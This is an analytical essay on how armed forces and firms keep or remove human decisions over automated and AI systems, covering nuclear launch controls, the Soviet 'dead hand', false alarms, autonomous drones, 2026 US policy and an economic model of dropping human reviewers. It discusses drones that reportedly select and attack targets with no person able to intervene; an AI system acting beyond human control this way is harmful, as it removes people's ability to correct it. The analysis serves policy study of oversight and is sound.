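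The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, accepted that locks were useful in certain areas but warned against rushing to install them on weapons that only Americans could reach. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops would be left with weapons that did not work. "We can be disarmed in effect", he said. He had reason to worry about communications, because the committee had found that one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

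The committee largely agreed with him. Its chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, had wanted protection against sabotage, espionage or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied country. But he complained that the administration was putting locks on weapons aboard American ships, where he thought they would only cause delay. Civilians were therefore on both sides of the dispute. The congressmen who had promoted the locks sided with the generals over weapons in American hands, and the president overruled both.

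Even then, how much a lock restricted a weapon's use depended on who was allowed to hold the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, and that if the American custodian standing next to the weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before. Feaver describes a wider "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

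Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, shows how long this could take. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO locks top priority in March. In August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on Minuteman until a feasibility report was ready. Blair (2015), who had served on a Minuteman launch crew, maintains that until 1977 the panel that unlocked the missiles was set to eight zeros, and that every crew knew it.

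The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair cites the Air Force's own 1973 technical manual, in which the code switches normally stand at 00000000 and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. According to SAC's official history for 1977, SAC needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". This is even stronger evidence that the crews had the code, whatever its digits were.

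Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed its launch controls partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one member nap while the other kept watch. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other. To compensate, SAC installed panels that needed a code sent by higher command with the launch order. In this case, saving on labour moved decision authority up to the president instead of removing it from people.

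Military resistance to the locks also softened when officers saw that they could disperse locked weapons from their bases in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without losing control of them. For decades, the Navy relied on procedures that involved much of the crew instead of putting such locks on its submarines, because a submerged submarine is difficult to reach by radio.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

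Soviet leaders also feared that a first strike would kill them before they could give an order. They rejected predelegation, which Blair calls anathema in a political culture of centralised control. Instead they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand".

In the usual description, the leadership switches the system on during a crisis. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, ground tremors and radiation, while the system checks whether its links to the high command still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, a small group of duty officers in a protected bunker gains the power to launch. They can fire command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. On this account, the sensing, checking and transmission are automatic, but relatively junior officers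 make the final decision. This is also a kind of predelegation, except that the officers receive their authority only when the system detects that the conditions are met.

Accounts differ on how much those officers matter, and whether a fully automatic version ever existed. Blair writes of an apparatus that "automated retaliation". In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation with two former American officials, Chris McGuire says that only one country, meaning Russia, has an automated decision system. But Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), states that in all known arrangements a national leader decides and a human chain of command passes on the order. Some accounts of Perimeter's origins partly reconcile these views. They say that designers considered a version without duty officers, in which the last human decision would be to switch the system on, but the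 leadership preferred to keep the officers. If that is right, Perimeter has a human in the loop, though a junior one under enormous pressure.

McGuire attributes the difference between the two countries to trust. He thinks Russian leaders automated because they did not trust their people to use the weapon, while American leaders are confident that their forces will carry out a valid order. His explanation calls for some caution because he is an American official describing an adversary, but it fits Blair's account of a leadership that would not share launch authority with its generals.

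It also complicates the idea that distrust of commanders protects human decisions. A leader who distrusts his officers can keep the decision for himself, as Kennedy tried to do with coded locks, or build a machine that will act after his death without the officers' loyalty. Distrust of officers explains why leaders want central control, but leaders also need some reason to distrust machines to keep the decision with a person.

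### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Both superpowers prepared to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's missiles land. Blair blames the American preparations on SAC's planners, who made early launch so important to their targeting that presidents could hardly choose to wait. General Lee Butler, who later commanded the strategic forces, said the planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could reach Washington in about six minutes. With so little time, a president might have kept the formal authority to decide while depending almost entirely on the people who judged the warning, which comes close to nominal oversight.

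Those people received several false warnings. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer at the American air defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations that should have detected the missiles, and the stations had detected none. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the number of incoming missiles on American displays change erratically. The officers on duty doubted the warning because the numbers made no sense and the sensors had again detected no attack.

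In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a few missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors before he could be sure that it was one. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch.

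People rejected all three warnings because they compared them with something outside the display. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the 1979 tape as a real attack, since a realistic exercise contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Only something able to look beyond the data could have recognised the mistake. This argument is persuasive if the AI receives the same feed as the display, but weaker if engineers connect it directly to the radar stations, because the officers discovered the mistake by asking those stations. However, the engineers would have to foresee the need for that check, whereas the officers could think of it during the alert.

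The alarms do not show that people generally judge such warnings well. Petrov was right, but one of his reasons, that a real attack would be larger, was risky. Blair describes declassified American studies that concluded a few Soviet weapons could destroy the leadership in Washington and its means of sending orders. He thinks the Soviet command was similarly fragile, so a small attack was not absurd. People also decided to fire on the Tornado in 2003, but the Patriot crew, unlike the officers of 1979 and 1980, had little to check its screen against.

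These officers were deciding what to tell people higher up, who might have had doubts of their own, not whether to launch. Pranay Vaddi, the other former official in ChinaTalk's conversation, says that nuclear states have since worked to avoid depending on one person who refuses to turn a key. The alarms are good evidence for having several people and independent sources between a warning and a launch, but weaker evidence for relying on the judgment of one person at the end of the chain, such as a president with six minutes to decide.

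### Pledges about AI since 2022

The recent American pledge to keep AI out of the decision also began with civilians. A national commission on AI recommended restrictions in 2021. In the middle of that year, McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a public statement. By his account, Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI decide. He thinks the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had "bigger fish to fry". This differs from the dispute over locks because the officials didn't want AI to decide, but saw no need to rule it out.

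The United States pledges to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Vaddi would not call this an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting, with no way to check that either keeps to it. That sentence is also narrower than the American pledge, because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it.

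According to Vaddi, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law, to encourage AI for supporting work such as combining sensor data and to direct the department to make sure that AI adds no new risk. He says the act also refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out decisions on nuclear use, which he thinks could cover any theatre commander with delegated authority as well as the president. If so, the law would bar a machine from taking a later step in the launch as well as the first. He adds that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2026 that the requirement for a human decision had not changed.

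Serving officers now defend the requirement for a human decision too, while asking for much more AI to support it. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman told a panel that the United States would lose if it did not consider AI for its nuclear command systems. He wants AI to process data and find the safest route for an order. He also wants a human in the loop, because the machine's output cannot be trusted if someone corrupts the data. This is a commander's concern about predictability, which better technology might one day resolve. Vaddi argues that using nuclear weapons is a political act and that an elected leader should weigh its consequences. That reason would still hold if the technology improved.

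The pledges do little about the advice that reaches the leader. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries about systems outside the nuclear command network, such as intelligence tools and language models that summarise reports. Their errors could spread from one system to another and reach a president who doesn't know that AI contributed to the briefing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make this worse in a crisis. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He had seen no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

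Saltini and Pan would go further and judge the whole system by its results. They suggest limiting the probability of an accidental launch, for example to one in ten million per year, as regulators of nuclear power stations do for serious accidents. Analysts would then trace each way a false warning could arise and multiply together the probabilities that each safeguard fails.

Suppose an AI issues a convincing false warning of an attack once a year. Backup systems miss one in a thousand of these errors, and human operators miss one in a hundred of those that get past the backups. A false warning would then reach the president about once in 100,000 years. To stay within the limit, the president would have to reject 99 out of every 100 false warnings, even though each had already convinced everyone else. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the backup uses the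 same model, or the operators have learned to trust the AI, the real risk could be much higher.

The numbers in such a calculation would be partly guesswork. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and those failures matter most here. But the exercise makes clear how much a promise of human control doesn't cover, since a president who decides alone on false information has still kept it.

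### Commanders or civilians

The American dispute was mostly about which person should decide. LeMay, Power and Lemnitzer wanted officers to be able to act when Washington could not, and none of them asked for a machine to act instead. This is plausibly because military commanders value control, predictability and having someone to answer for the result. A simpler explanation is that a general who wants authority for himself has no reason to give it to a computer. Also, until recently no computer could have judged the situation well, so officers never had to turn down a good substitute.

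The evidence that civilians kept the decision at the top is much better. Truman refused to hand over the bombs, and Kennedy ordered locks that the Joint Chiefs thought dangerous. In a memo, Kennedy's adviser listed American forces among those who might use the weapons without permission. But civilians were inconsistent. Eisenhower signed the predelegation orders, Kennedy left them in place, and the congressional committee wanted locks mainly for weapons within reach of allies. The change that took the code away from Minuteman crews began with SAC's own wish to save money.

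The president therefore kept the authority mainly because of civilian distrust. Command culture explains at most part of why the decision stayed with a human. Nuclear weapons are also so destructive, and decisions to use them so rare, that leaders might have kept those decisions for themselves regardless of command culture.

Outsiders imposed the locks on a powerful organisation that resisted them. This weakens the claim that armed forces kept people in the decision for their own motives, and with it the objection that firms cannot be expected to do the same. But those outsiders had unusual powers. The president commanded the generals, a civilian agency designed the locks, and Congress only had to fund the administration's $23.3 million request. Even so, fifteen years passed between Kennedy's order for locks in Europe and the removal of the codes from Minuteman launch centres.

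## When militaries take humans out of the decision

Armed forces do hand decisions to attack over to machines, despite commanders' reasons for keeping them. They do so under four pressures: too little time for a person to react, lost communications, too many weapons for one operator to watch, and the cost of crews. The first two have led armed forces to let machines choose individual targets, at least in some cases. The other two have mostly led them to automate the tasks around a decision, although these pressures can leave the person who decides with little attention to spare.

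### Too little time

A warship's radar can first detect a missile skimming the waves from roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in a little over 80 seconds, and at 800 metres per second in about 30. The crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire, possibly against several missiles at once. The Phalanx gun, a last defence, fires only in the final couple of kilometres, so it has less than seven seconds to stop even the slower missile.

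Navies let some weapons fire automatically. Once the crew switches the Phalanx gun to automatic, it searches for, tracks and shoots at anything that moves like an attacking missile. Aegis, the American system that directs a ship's longer-range missiles, also has an automatic mode. Officers set criteria in advance, such as speed, height and direction, and the system engages anything that meets them unless somebody stops it. The system selects the target and the moment to fire, but the captain still decides whether to use the mode, what the criteria are and when to switch it off. The captain can keep it off in a strait full of airliners and friendly helicopters.

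Formally this is a human on the loop, but nobody can usefully review a decision in seven seconds. The captain's real control comes earlier, when choosing the settings. Giving up approval of each shot also serves a commander's own interests, since insisting on it could lose the ship. Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 for the same reason.

The argument that there is no time for a human to decide justifies automatic fire at an incoming missile, but not at a fuel depot that will still be there tomorrow. The Pentagon's directive makes roughly this distinction by not requiring senior review for supervised defences against sudden or massed attack.

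### Lost communications

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link, which carries video to the pilot and steering commands to the drone. Jamming often cuts the link in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's equipment.

One remedy is to let the drone finish an attack that a person began. Just Security describes early versions of the American Switchblade 600 as mostly piloted by people but able to pursue a selected target after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens. The drones could correct their course without a signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard software, and detonate on impact. In such attacks a person still chooses the target but can't call off the attack once the drone takes over the final approach, even if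 a bus stops beside the target in the last few seconds.

Other drones reportedly also choose the target. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which according to Ukrainian intelligence can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* recounts two cases from 2026. In June, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that ten AI-controlled drones had lost their link, identified targets by themselves and attacked, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. People still decide to launch such drones and roughly where to send them, but the drones select whom to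 hit.

None of this evidence is independent. Kokhanovskyy develops drones, and the other two accounts are Ukrainian descriptions of an enemy's weapons. A missing antenna shows that nobody could steer or stop the drone, but it doesn't show that the drone selected its own target. It might have used its cameras to navigate to a stored location. Similarly, some analysts thought the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, but its manufacturer denied it.

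Still, if even one of these accounts is accurate, armed forces have used weapons that choose and attack targets with no person able to intervene. They would then usually, but not always, keep people in decisions to use force. The exceptions also come from a major war, where an army that insists on a working link to its weapons may be unable to carry out an attack.

### One operator, many drones

If one operator supervises twenty drones and each drone finds a possible target every two minutes, the operator has on average six seconds to assess each target. The army can add operators, fly fewer drones, let software discard the less likely targets, or let the drones attack without an operator's approval.

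Anduril's Altius drones are an example of the third option. The company advertises teams of cheap drones under a single operator, and its software can recognise and track targets and coordinate the group. The machines now do the searching and sorting, while the operator reportedly still makes the final decision. The Ukrainian and Russian drones that reportedly attacked alone did so because they had no link to an operator, so they don't show that armies have adopted the fourth option just because they have too many drones to control.

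However, a large number of targets can weaken a decision even when a person still makes it. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran in early 2026, and AI systems helped them keep that pace. This averages one target every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, and planners may have approved part of the list long before, so we can't infer from the average how long anyone spent on a single target. But checking a thousand targets carefully takes a great deal of labour, however an army divides it.

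In the first days of that war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in the city of Minab, beside an Iranian naval base. An estimated 120 children were killed, according to Bloomberg News. The cause was reportedly outdated data that labelled the school a military facility, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. These reports do not establish that AI caused the error. If people approved the strike, as the Pentagon's account of its practice implies, they missed the wrong label. A faster pace leaves less time to look for such errors.

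More automation might help here. Some targeting experts hope that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Ramos, who opposes letting machines decide in close combat, thinks a system that pointed out contradictions between his sensors in Afghanistan might have changed the outcome. Used this way, AI gives reviewers more time for doubtful cases, but an army that used it only to find more targets would put them under more pressure.

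### Smaller crews

In the early 2000s, the US Navy tried to save on personnel costs by running its ships with fewer sailors. It cut crews on existing destroyers and designed the new littoral combat ship for a core crew of about 40. It expected automated equipment, contractors and staff on shore to do the rest of the work.

The savings were hard to keep. Crews worked very long hours and fell behind on maintenance, and the Navy later put sailors back, including on the littoral combat ships. In 2017 the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Investigators found poor seamanship, inadequate training and fatigue. The McCain's crew had also lost track of which console controlled the steering. Understaffing probably made the fatigue worse, but the collisions had other causes too, so they are weak evidence about the effect of crew size.

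This case fits the objection about firms least well, although its motive is the closest to a firm's. To save wages, the Navy automated labour such as watching engines and pumps, but the captain kept the authority to fire weapons. When Strategic Air Command wanted smaller missile crews in the 1970s, this even led to launch authority moving up the chain of command. Small crews create a less direct danger, which is that fewer people are awake and paying attention when the captain needs somebody to notice a mistake.

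Drones may change this, because the operator accounts for a large part of their cost. Having a pilot for every aircraft adds relatively little to the cost of a fighter jet, but a lot to the cost of a drone that is priced at a few hundred dollars and flies once.

### The 2026 changes in American policy

Joint targeting doctrine is the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

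This would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. However, an "action" in targeting could mean pointing a satellite at a suspicious building as well as firing at it. The passage is also in a new chapter on the future, and it authorises no particular weapon. Bloomberg News calls the document the most explicit sign yet of a Pentagon focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. That fairly describes where the planners think war is going, but the quoted passages don't support it if it means that the planners have already decided to remove people.

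The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), whose main purpose is to speed up the use of AI. The published text orders an update of Directive 3000.09 so that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it does not require human approval of attacks. The phrase "human oversight" appears only once, in a complaint that competitors disregard it. The memorandum will also have a classified annex.

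The 90 days allowed for the update ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon was still revising the directive in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post. There is no public sign that it had issued a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The content of the next version is unknown.

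American diplomats hinted at their government's preferences in early September, at United Nations talks in Geneva on possible rules for autonomous weapons. On the last day, the American and Russian delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours. They secured the removal of requirements that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike and that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, also based on the Washington Post.

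Commanders want predictable weapons, and the Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing, so the United States was probably objecting to an international rule that might one day bind it. Its position on verification is harder to explain this way, because the directive has never required a person to verify each target. The government is unlikely to add that requirement at home after just opposing it abroad.

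At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots, and set 1 October 2027 as the date for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November calls for initial operational capability by that date and for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo includes "winning the cost exchange" in the command's mission, meaning that its weapons should cost less than the enemy loses to them or spends on stopping them.

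The command is still a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create it under existing law, but that its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation and its special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. The published plans cover buying weapons, training people and organising units, but do not specify who approves a strike.

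The command could still change who argues for human control. Officers whose expertise is in deciding when to shoot have a professional reason to resist automation. Hegseth also announced new military specialities and career paths for "autonomous warfighters". The Army has ordered new autonomous units and faster delivery of several kinds of autonomous system, including artillery and combat vehicles, by the 2028 fiscal year. In ten years, some senior officers may owe their promotions to these systems. They would still want weapons that do what they expect, but they would have less reason to argue for keeping a person in each decision.

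### Promises to keep a person in the decision

Pentagon officials deny that they are removing humans from decisions. One told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is direct evidence that the new doctrine does not describe present practice. But the statement does not define "critical", and it covers what the department does now, while the disputed chapter is about the future.

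Another official went further and told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require that. A US colonel made a similar mistake in 2021 when he said that policy required a person within the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described him as "simply wrong". The official may have meant only that a person always launches the weapon, but by that definition a landmine also has a human in the loop, because someone laid it.

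NSPM-11 is weaker evidence for human control than its language suggests. It praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" and defines a chain of command as a succession of individuals, so authority has to pass through people. But its sentence on commanders' accountability refers to privacy and civil liberties obligations, not to decisions to kill. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on, a current issue since the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* assesses a policy that places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Much of this language therefore protects commanders' authority from companies and regulators, and does less to settle which decisions commanders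 may pass to a machine.

The memorandum's most useful safeguard may be its requirement that AI systems be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them as needed. A ship's automatic defences meet this requirement if the crew can switch them off. A drone that has lost its link is a harder case, because nobody can correct it. A strict reading of the requirement would rule out drones that keep choosing targets after they lose contact, while a looser one would allow them if the area and duration of their search were limited beforehand.

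The draft annual defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would put more detail into law. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allow commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the conditions that would make these phrases specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails. The system must record the data and logic it uses to select targets, and the Pentagon must collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

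Apart from the nuclear ban, these conditions mostly describe a human on the loop. They would greatly improve accountability, since investigators could see why a weapon chose a target, but they do not clearly require a person to approve the choice. The committee also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang considers final passage uncertain, and the House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The proposed Pentagon budget would cut by two-thirds the office that would test these weapons.

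### The GAO's survey of ten projects

Requirements on paper also depend on whether the people building the systems follow them. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included systems for identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports what the ten officials responsible told the auditors:

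| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| Requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The tenets come from a 2021 memo that stresses oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. They are nonbinding guidance, but most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow them.

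The first figure may be less worrying than it sounds, since a team that has identified risks may be more careful than one that has found none. The other two are more troubling because a person cannot supervise a system that nobody has arranged to monitor. Still, some projects were at an early stage, and "don't know" does not mean that nobody will monitor them. Ten projects are too few to describe the other 290 or more. Even if the GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about one in eight to three in four.

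The GAO's finding on staff does not depend on that sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten positions for the division that helps to teach these guidelines, but by February 2026 it had filled three and was unlikely to fill the rest. It agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and to clarify who oversees what, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Saving on labour in the armed forces may therefore weaken human control most by reducing the number of people who check machines before the machines reach a commander.

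### Whether military competition erodes human control

Suppose two armies both require human approval before a drone attacks. If one drops the requirement, its drones can strike ten seconds sooner and keep working under jamming. The other must then accept worse losses or drop the requirement too. Both might prefer that everyone keep it, but neither wants to be the only one that does. If armed forces behave this way, they resemble firms that follow a rival's cost-cutting, and the military precedent for restraint is weaker.

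American officials openly reason this way. The Congressional Research Service notes the argument that the United States might have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In January 2026 Hegseth called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In Ukraine, both sides have reportedly used drones that attack without a link to an operator.

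Rivals could try to agree on limits, as nuclear powers sometimes have. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why this is harder for AI. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. AI has no equivalent test that experts everywhere would accept. For example, a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't can have the same camera, chip and explosive, and the owner can convert one into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave.

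But unreliable weapons also harm the armies that use them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that he is not very worried about the coming revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. The Patriot shootdowns support his view, since commanders restricted the system after it had killed friendly aircrews. However, losing its own pilots harms an army at once, whereas the deaths of three civilians in an enemy city may not harm it at all. Competition therefore gives commanders a strong reason to keep weapons from hitting their own side and a much weaker one to protect anybody else.

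Another reply is that commanders can keep control without approving each target, by setting limits within which automatic action is acceptable. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, takes roughly this view in the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He can imagine AI determining what to hit, provided people are confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". He requires predictability, and having a person approve each attack is only one way to achieve it.

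The reply works well for Phalanx, because the captain can largely predict its targets. It works less well for a drone that searches a town for an hour, because many things there can look like a military vehicle and people move around. Both commanders set limits, but only the captain has a good idea of what will happen within them.

Competition also gives a commander who is losing a reason to loosen these limits, because a drone finds more targets when it can search a larger area for longer. The commander can do this without formally giving up control. For Kokhanovskyy's ten drones, how much the commander decided would depend on how large an area they could search, for how long, and what else was in it. If the area was a stretch of trench containing only soldiers, the commander had made most of the decision before the drones took off.

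## How firms gain from removing human decisions

A firm gains from removing a human approval step if the step costs more than the firm would lose from the errors it prevents. Customers and strangers bear part of the damage from a wrong decision, so a firm may make more money without a reviewer even if she prevents far more harm than she costs.

### The review condition

A firm that cares only about money keeps a reviewer if

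**s × e × p × L > c + d**

The left side is what review saves the firm on an average decision, and the right side is what review costs. The model is illustrative. The figures below are invented and describe an insurer whose software decides claims.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | The machine's error rate | 0.5% |
| e | The share of errors that the reviewer catches | 20% |
| L | The loss from each error, whoever suffers it | $20,000 |
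| s | The internalised share of harm, meaning the fraction of the damage that the firm pays for | 0.2 |
| c | The labour cost of one review | $4 |
| d | The cost of the delay from one review | $1 |

The insurer's software makes one error in every 200 decisions, and each error causes an average of $20,000 of harm, or $100 per decision. The human reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, which prevents $20 of harm per decision. Her review costs $5 per decision, so keeping her benefits society as a whole. But the insurer pays for only a fifth of the damage, so her review saves it only $4 per decision, and it drops her. It would keep her only if it paid for more than a quarter of the damage.

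Over 10 million decisions a year, reviewers cost this insurer $50 million. They catch 10,000 of the 50,000 errors, which prevents $200 million of harm. If the insurer dismisses the reviewers, it saves $50 million and pays $40 million more for errors. It gains $10 million, and everyone else loses $160 million.

The insurer's managers might not see anything wrong with this. The reviewers change one decision in a thousand, so each error they catch costs $5,000 in wages and delay, while letting it through would have cost $4,000. The managers also know the $5,000 much more precisely, because they can read the wages off the payroll but have to estimate the cost of an uncaught error.

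The insurer could also review only some decisions. Suppose it can identify the riskiest tenth of claims, which contain half of all errors. The error rate in that group is 2.5%, so each review saves the insurer $20, well above its $5 cost. In the other nine-tenths, a review saves the insurer only about $2.20, so it stops reviewing those claims. Those reviews would still be worth their cost to society, since each prevents about $11 of harm, but the insurer keeps the most useful reviews without being legally required to.

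Removing a reviewer can also be the right choice for society. If better software cut the error rate to 0.1%, each review would cost $5 but prevent only $4 of harm on average. Even an insurer that paid for all the damage it caused would then be right to stop the reviews.

### Labour and delay

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they separate two effects of giving a task to a machine. Workers lose the task, and production becomes cheaper, which can create demand for workers elsewhere. If the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, the loss to workers is large but the savings are small. They call such inventions "so-so technologies".

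For example, when the insurer removes its reviewers, employees lose $40 million in wages but the insurer gains only $10 million, so it has little extra to spend on lower premiums or new staff. These figures exclude the harm to everyone else.

An insurer can save most of the labour of handling claims without giving up any decision authority. Suppose an employee needs an hour to collect the documents and calculate the payment for a claim, and a manager needs six minutes to approve it. Automating the preparation saves ten times as much time as removing the approval, so a sensible insurer automates the preparation first. Approval then goes from about a tenth of the human work to all of it, and every claim waits for a manager. The pressure to remove the decision is therefore strongest after a firm has automated everything around it.

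Delays for human approval also matter more as the rest of the work gets faster. A day's wait adds little to a claim that takes three weeks to prepare, but it is most of the total time when software prepares the claim in a minute. An AI agent that needs permission at six in the evening may sit idle until nine the next morning.

Some decisions also cost far more than $4 to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of verifying a task as the checker's wage multiplied by the time before the outcome becomes clear, divided by the stock of human experience. A person can check a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, which is why, according to the paper, such uses of AI spread first. A business loan may take years to go bad. The paper predicts that as machines take over more tasks with slow outcomes, "deploying unverified systems becomes privately rational".

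Catalini and colleagues also expect reviewers to get worse. People learn to recognise a bad claim or bad code by handling many ordinary ones, and junior staff lose that practice when machines do the routine work. In the review condition, e would fall and skilled reviewers would become more expensive, so a firm that automated junior jobs this year would in ten years have less reason to keep its reviewers. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure how quickly it works.

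### Harm that others pay for

The insurer in the example pays for only a fifth of the damage it causes, because some customers never notice an error. Others notice but don't think it is worth a lawyer's fee, or cannot prove what went wrong inside the software.

Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, analysed a different reason in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. Suppose a start-up with assets of $10 million has an AI agent that controls equipment in other companies' factories. One decision in a million causes an accident that costs $100 million, so the average harm is $100 per decision, as at the insurer. A reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors again prevents $20 of harm for $5. But the start-up can pay for at most a tenth of an accident, so the reviewer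 saves it no more than $2 per decision, and it does without her. If its agent makes 10,000 decisions a year, it should expect one accident in a century, which its owners will probably never see.

Courts could make the insurer keep its reviewers by awarding larger damages, which the insurer can afford to pay, but larger awards would not change what the start-up does because it already stands to lose everything.

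Firms bear nearly all the losses from some of their machines' errors. Catalini and colleagues mention the collapse of Zillow Offers in 2021. Zillow, an American property company, had bought houses at prices set with the help of an algorithm that systematically overvalued them, and it bore the loss because it owned the houses. A company whose coding agent can delete the company's customer database is in a similar position. The claim that firms gain by removing human decisions is therefore weaker where the errors hurt the firm than where they hurt outsiders.

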